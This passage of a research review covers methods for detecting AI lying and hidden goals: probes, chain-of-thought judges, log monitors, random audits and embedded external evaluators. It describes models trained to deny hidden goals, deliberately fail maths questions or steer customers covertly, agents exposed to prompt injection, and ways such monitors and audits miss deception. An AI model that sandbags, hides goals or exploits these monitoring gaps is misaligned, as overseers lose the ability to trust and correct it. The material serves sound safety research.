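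A badly set threshold can also distort the results. An earlier probe reportedly caught 96% of lies in one test with a 1% false alarm rate. When *Did you lie?* corrected an apparent error in how the threshold was set, the probe caught only 73.2%.

### Instructed lies and trained lies

*Did you lie?* tested four detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters answered trivia questions under prompts that gave them various reasons to lie. The researchers used only questions each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

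The second test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie about seven hidden behaviours, such as deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. To check that a model knew it was lying, they kept only conversations in which its chain of thought showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the chain of thought too, so it might not have reflected what the model believed. They therefore also gave unfamiliar tasks, such as a translation task, to the models that failed at maths and the models with beliefs about gender.

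The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | Another model's reading of the reasoning and answer | about 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model says yes or no to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
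| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 questions unrelated to the lie | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge did best partly because the researchers had removed lies that didn't show in the reasoning. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch a model that has learned to keep a lie out of its chain of thought.

Fine-tuning caused the drop in the Did-You-Lie probe's accuracy. The probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, gave a model the same secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe did poorly partly because its threshold was chosen on ordinary conversations. Its scores still carried some information, since it ranked a random trained lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time.

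*Did you lie?* concludes that such detectors might give auditors useful leads. They can't yet support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal".

### Why good test cases are scarce

A detector for strategic deception needs testing on examples that are certainly strategic deception. In November 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that the field lacks such examples because apparent deception usually has other explanations:

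- **Reflex:** A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything, just as a dog that whines to go out may have learned only that whining opens the door.
- **Role-play:** One test casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents, who has to tell the president whether there was a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture, which suggests that it was writing fiction.
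- **Changed beliefs:** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to make it say otherwise. It may have believed the prompt, in which case it wasn't lying.

The paper describes five ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could take labels from chains of thought that openly describe a deception, but a detector trained on these might recognise only deception that the model puts into words. They could train a belief into a model, but they would have to check that the training worked. They could study agents in realistic settings, where actions provide evidence, but each action would have more possible explanations. Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but nobody can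 confirm this without examples known to be strategic lies.

### A larger training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reports better results from training probes on known falsehoods. Its dataset has 163,016 conversations, and the text of each one alone shows whether the final statement is false. In many of them, a model answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the model says yes or no. The true-or-false labels don't depend on a particular model's beliefs, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 1% are wrong.

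The probes were tested on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from *Did you lie?*. The same denial can be true from one model and false from another, so nobody could identify the lies from the text alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one of the new probes had a median score of 0.91. The best probes in the June study scored 0.75 on trained lies, although the two tests weren't identical.

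A much simpler method also had a median score of 0.91. The researchers asked each model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. They could therefore detect a lie even when the model's answer was a denial, and an auditor would need access only to the probabilities.

The probes can miss a goal that is inactive during the test. One model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. A probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% of them when it identified a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An auditor who didn't know about the two kinds of customer could easily have concluded that the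 model had no hidden goal.

False alarms also add up over a long task. The coding sessions described earlier had a median of 59 actions. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, about 45% of harmless sessions of that length would contain at least one false alarm. Attackers can also target the probes.

### Detecting exposure to an injection

Labels are much easier to get for prompt injection, because the researchers know where they put the hidden instructions. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled each point in an agent's work by whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They then applied a simple probe to the model's activations from just before it responded.

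The researchers tested the probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in AgentDojo, using tasks, attacks and system prompts that the probes hadn't seen in training. The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers reported whichever layer of each model did best on the test data.

A probe on one model can also detect injections in other models' transcripts. When Qwen3-8B read the other agents' transcripts, its probe did about as well as each agent's own probe. A company might therefore use a small open model to screen the work of a commercial agent whose activations it can't see.

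The labels record whether the agent read an injection, not whether it obeyed. If the agent's final message omits an injected action, the probe can warn the user that the agent read something suspicious, but the user still needs the log to find out what the agent did. The probe can also give the user reason to question actions that look normal in the log, such as marking an email as read.

Software can also act on the warning before any harm occurs. Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a prefill that started the agent's reasoning with a caution about injected instructions. On a difficult set of attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the model completed.

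### Logs and random audits

A reviewer can use a log to judge an agent without relying on what the agent says about itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether monitors could tell steps towards a secret side task from ordinary steps. The monitors read the agent's actions and their results, but not its reasoning or system prompt. The best of them scored 0.977 and 0.976 in two simulated environments, compared with 0.987 and 0.980 for the best probes.

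The difference was larger when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a log monitor did. But a log monitor doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so a customer could use one on a commercial agent.

Logs are little help with reports that aren't about actions. They can't show whether a model was 90% sure of an answer, or whether a company rule caused a refusal. A random audit can check these reports if the auditors look up the right answers or rerun cases without the rule. As the worked example of 10,000 tasks showed, an audit can also reveal that a model has stopped flagging its harmful work, but it is less useful against a narrow attack. If an attacker hides only ten harmful tasks, an audit of 5% of the work will miss all ten about 60% of the time.

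### Outside investigators

A developer that falsifies its model's reports could also alter the logs or choose which cases the auditors see. Cryptographic proof can expose some false confidence scores, and investigators with good tools can find some behaviours that a model denies, but both methods require the developer's cooperation.

Testing a finished model is not enough to check its developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

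That month, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

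These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the arrangement works, though its subject is how much AI speeds up the company's research rather than self-reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence was missing, so readers know where they have to take METR's word.

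The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. In a letter dated December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked instead for a confidential copy by December 11.

OpenAI began a similar pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

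The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the company redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.
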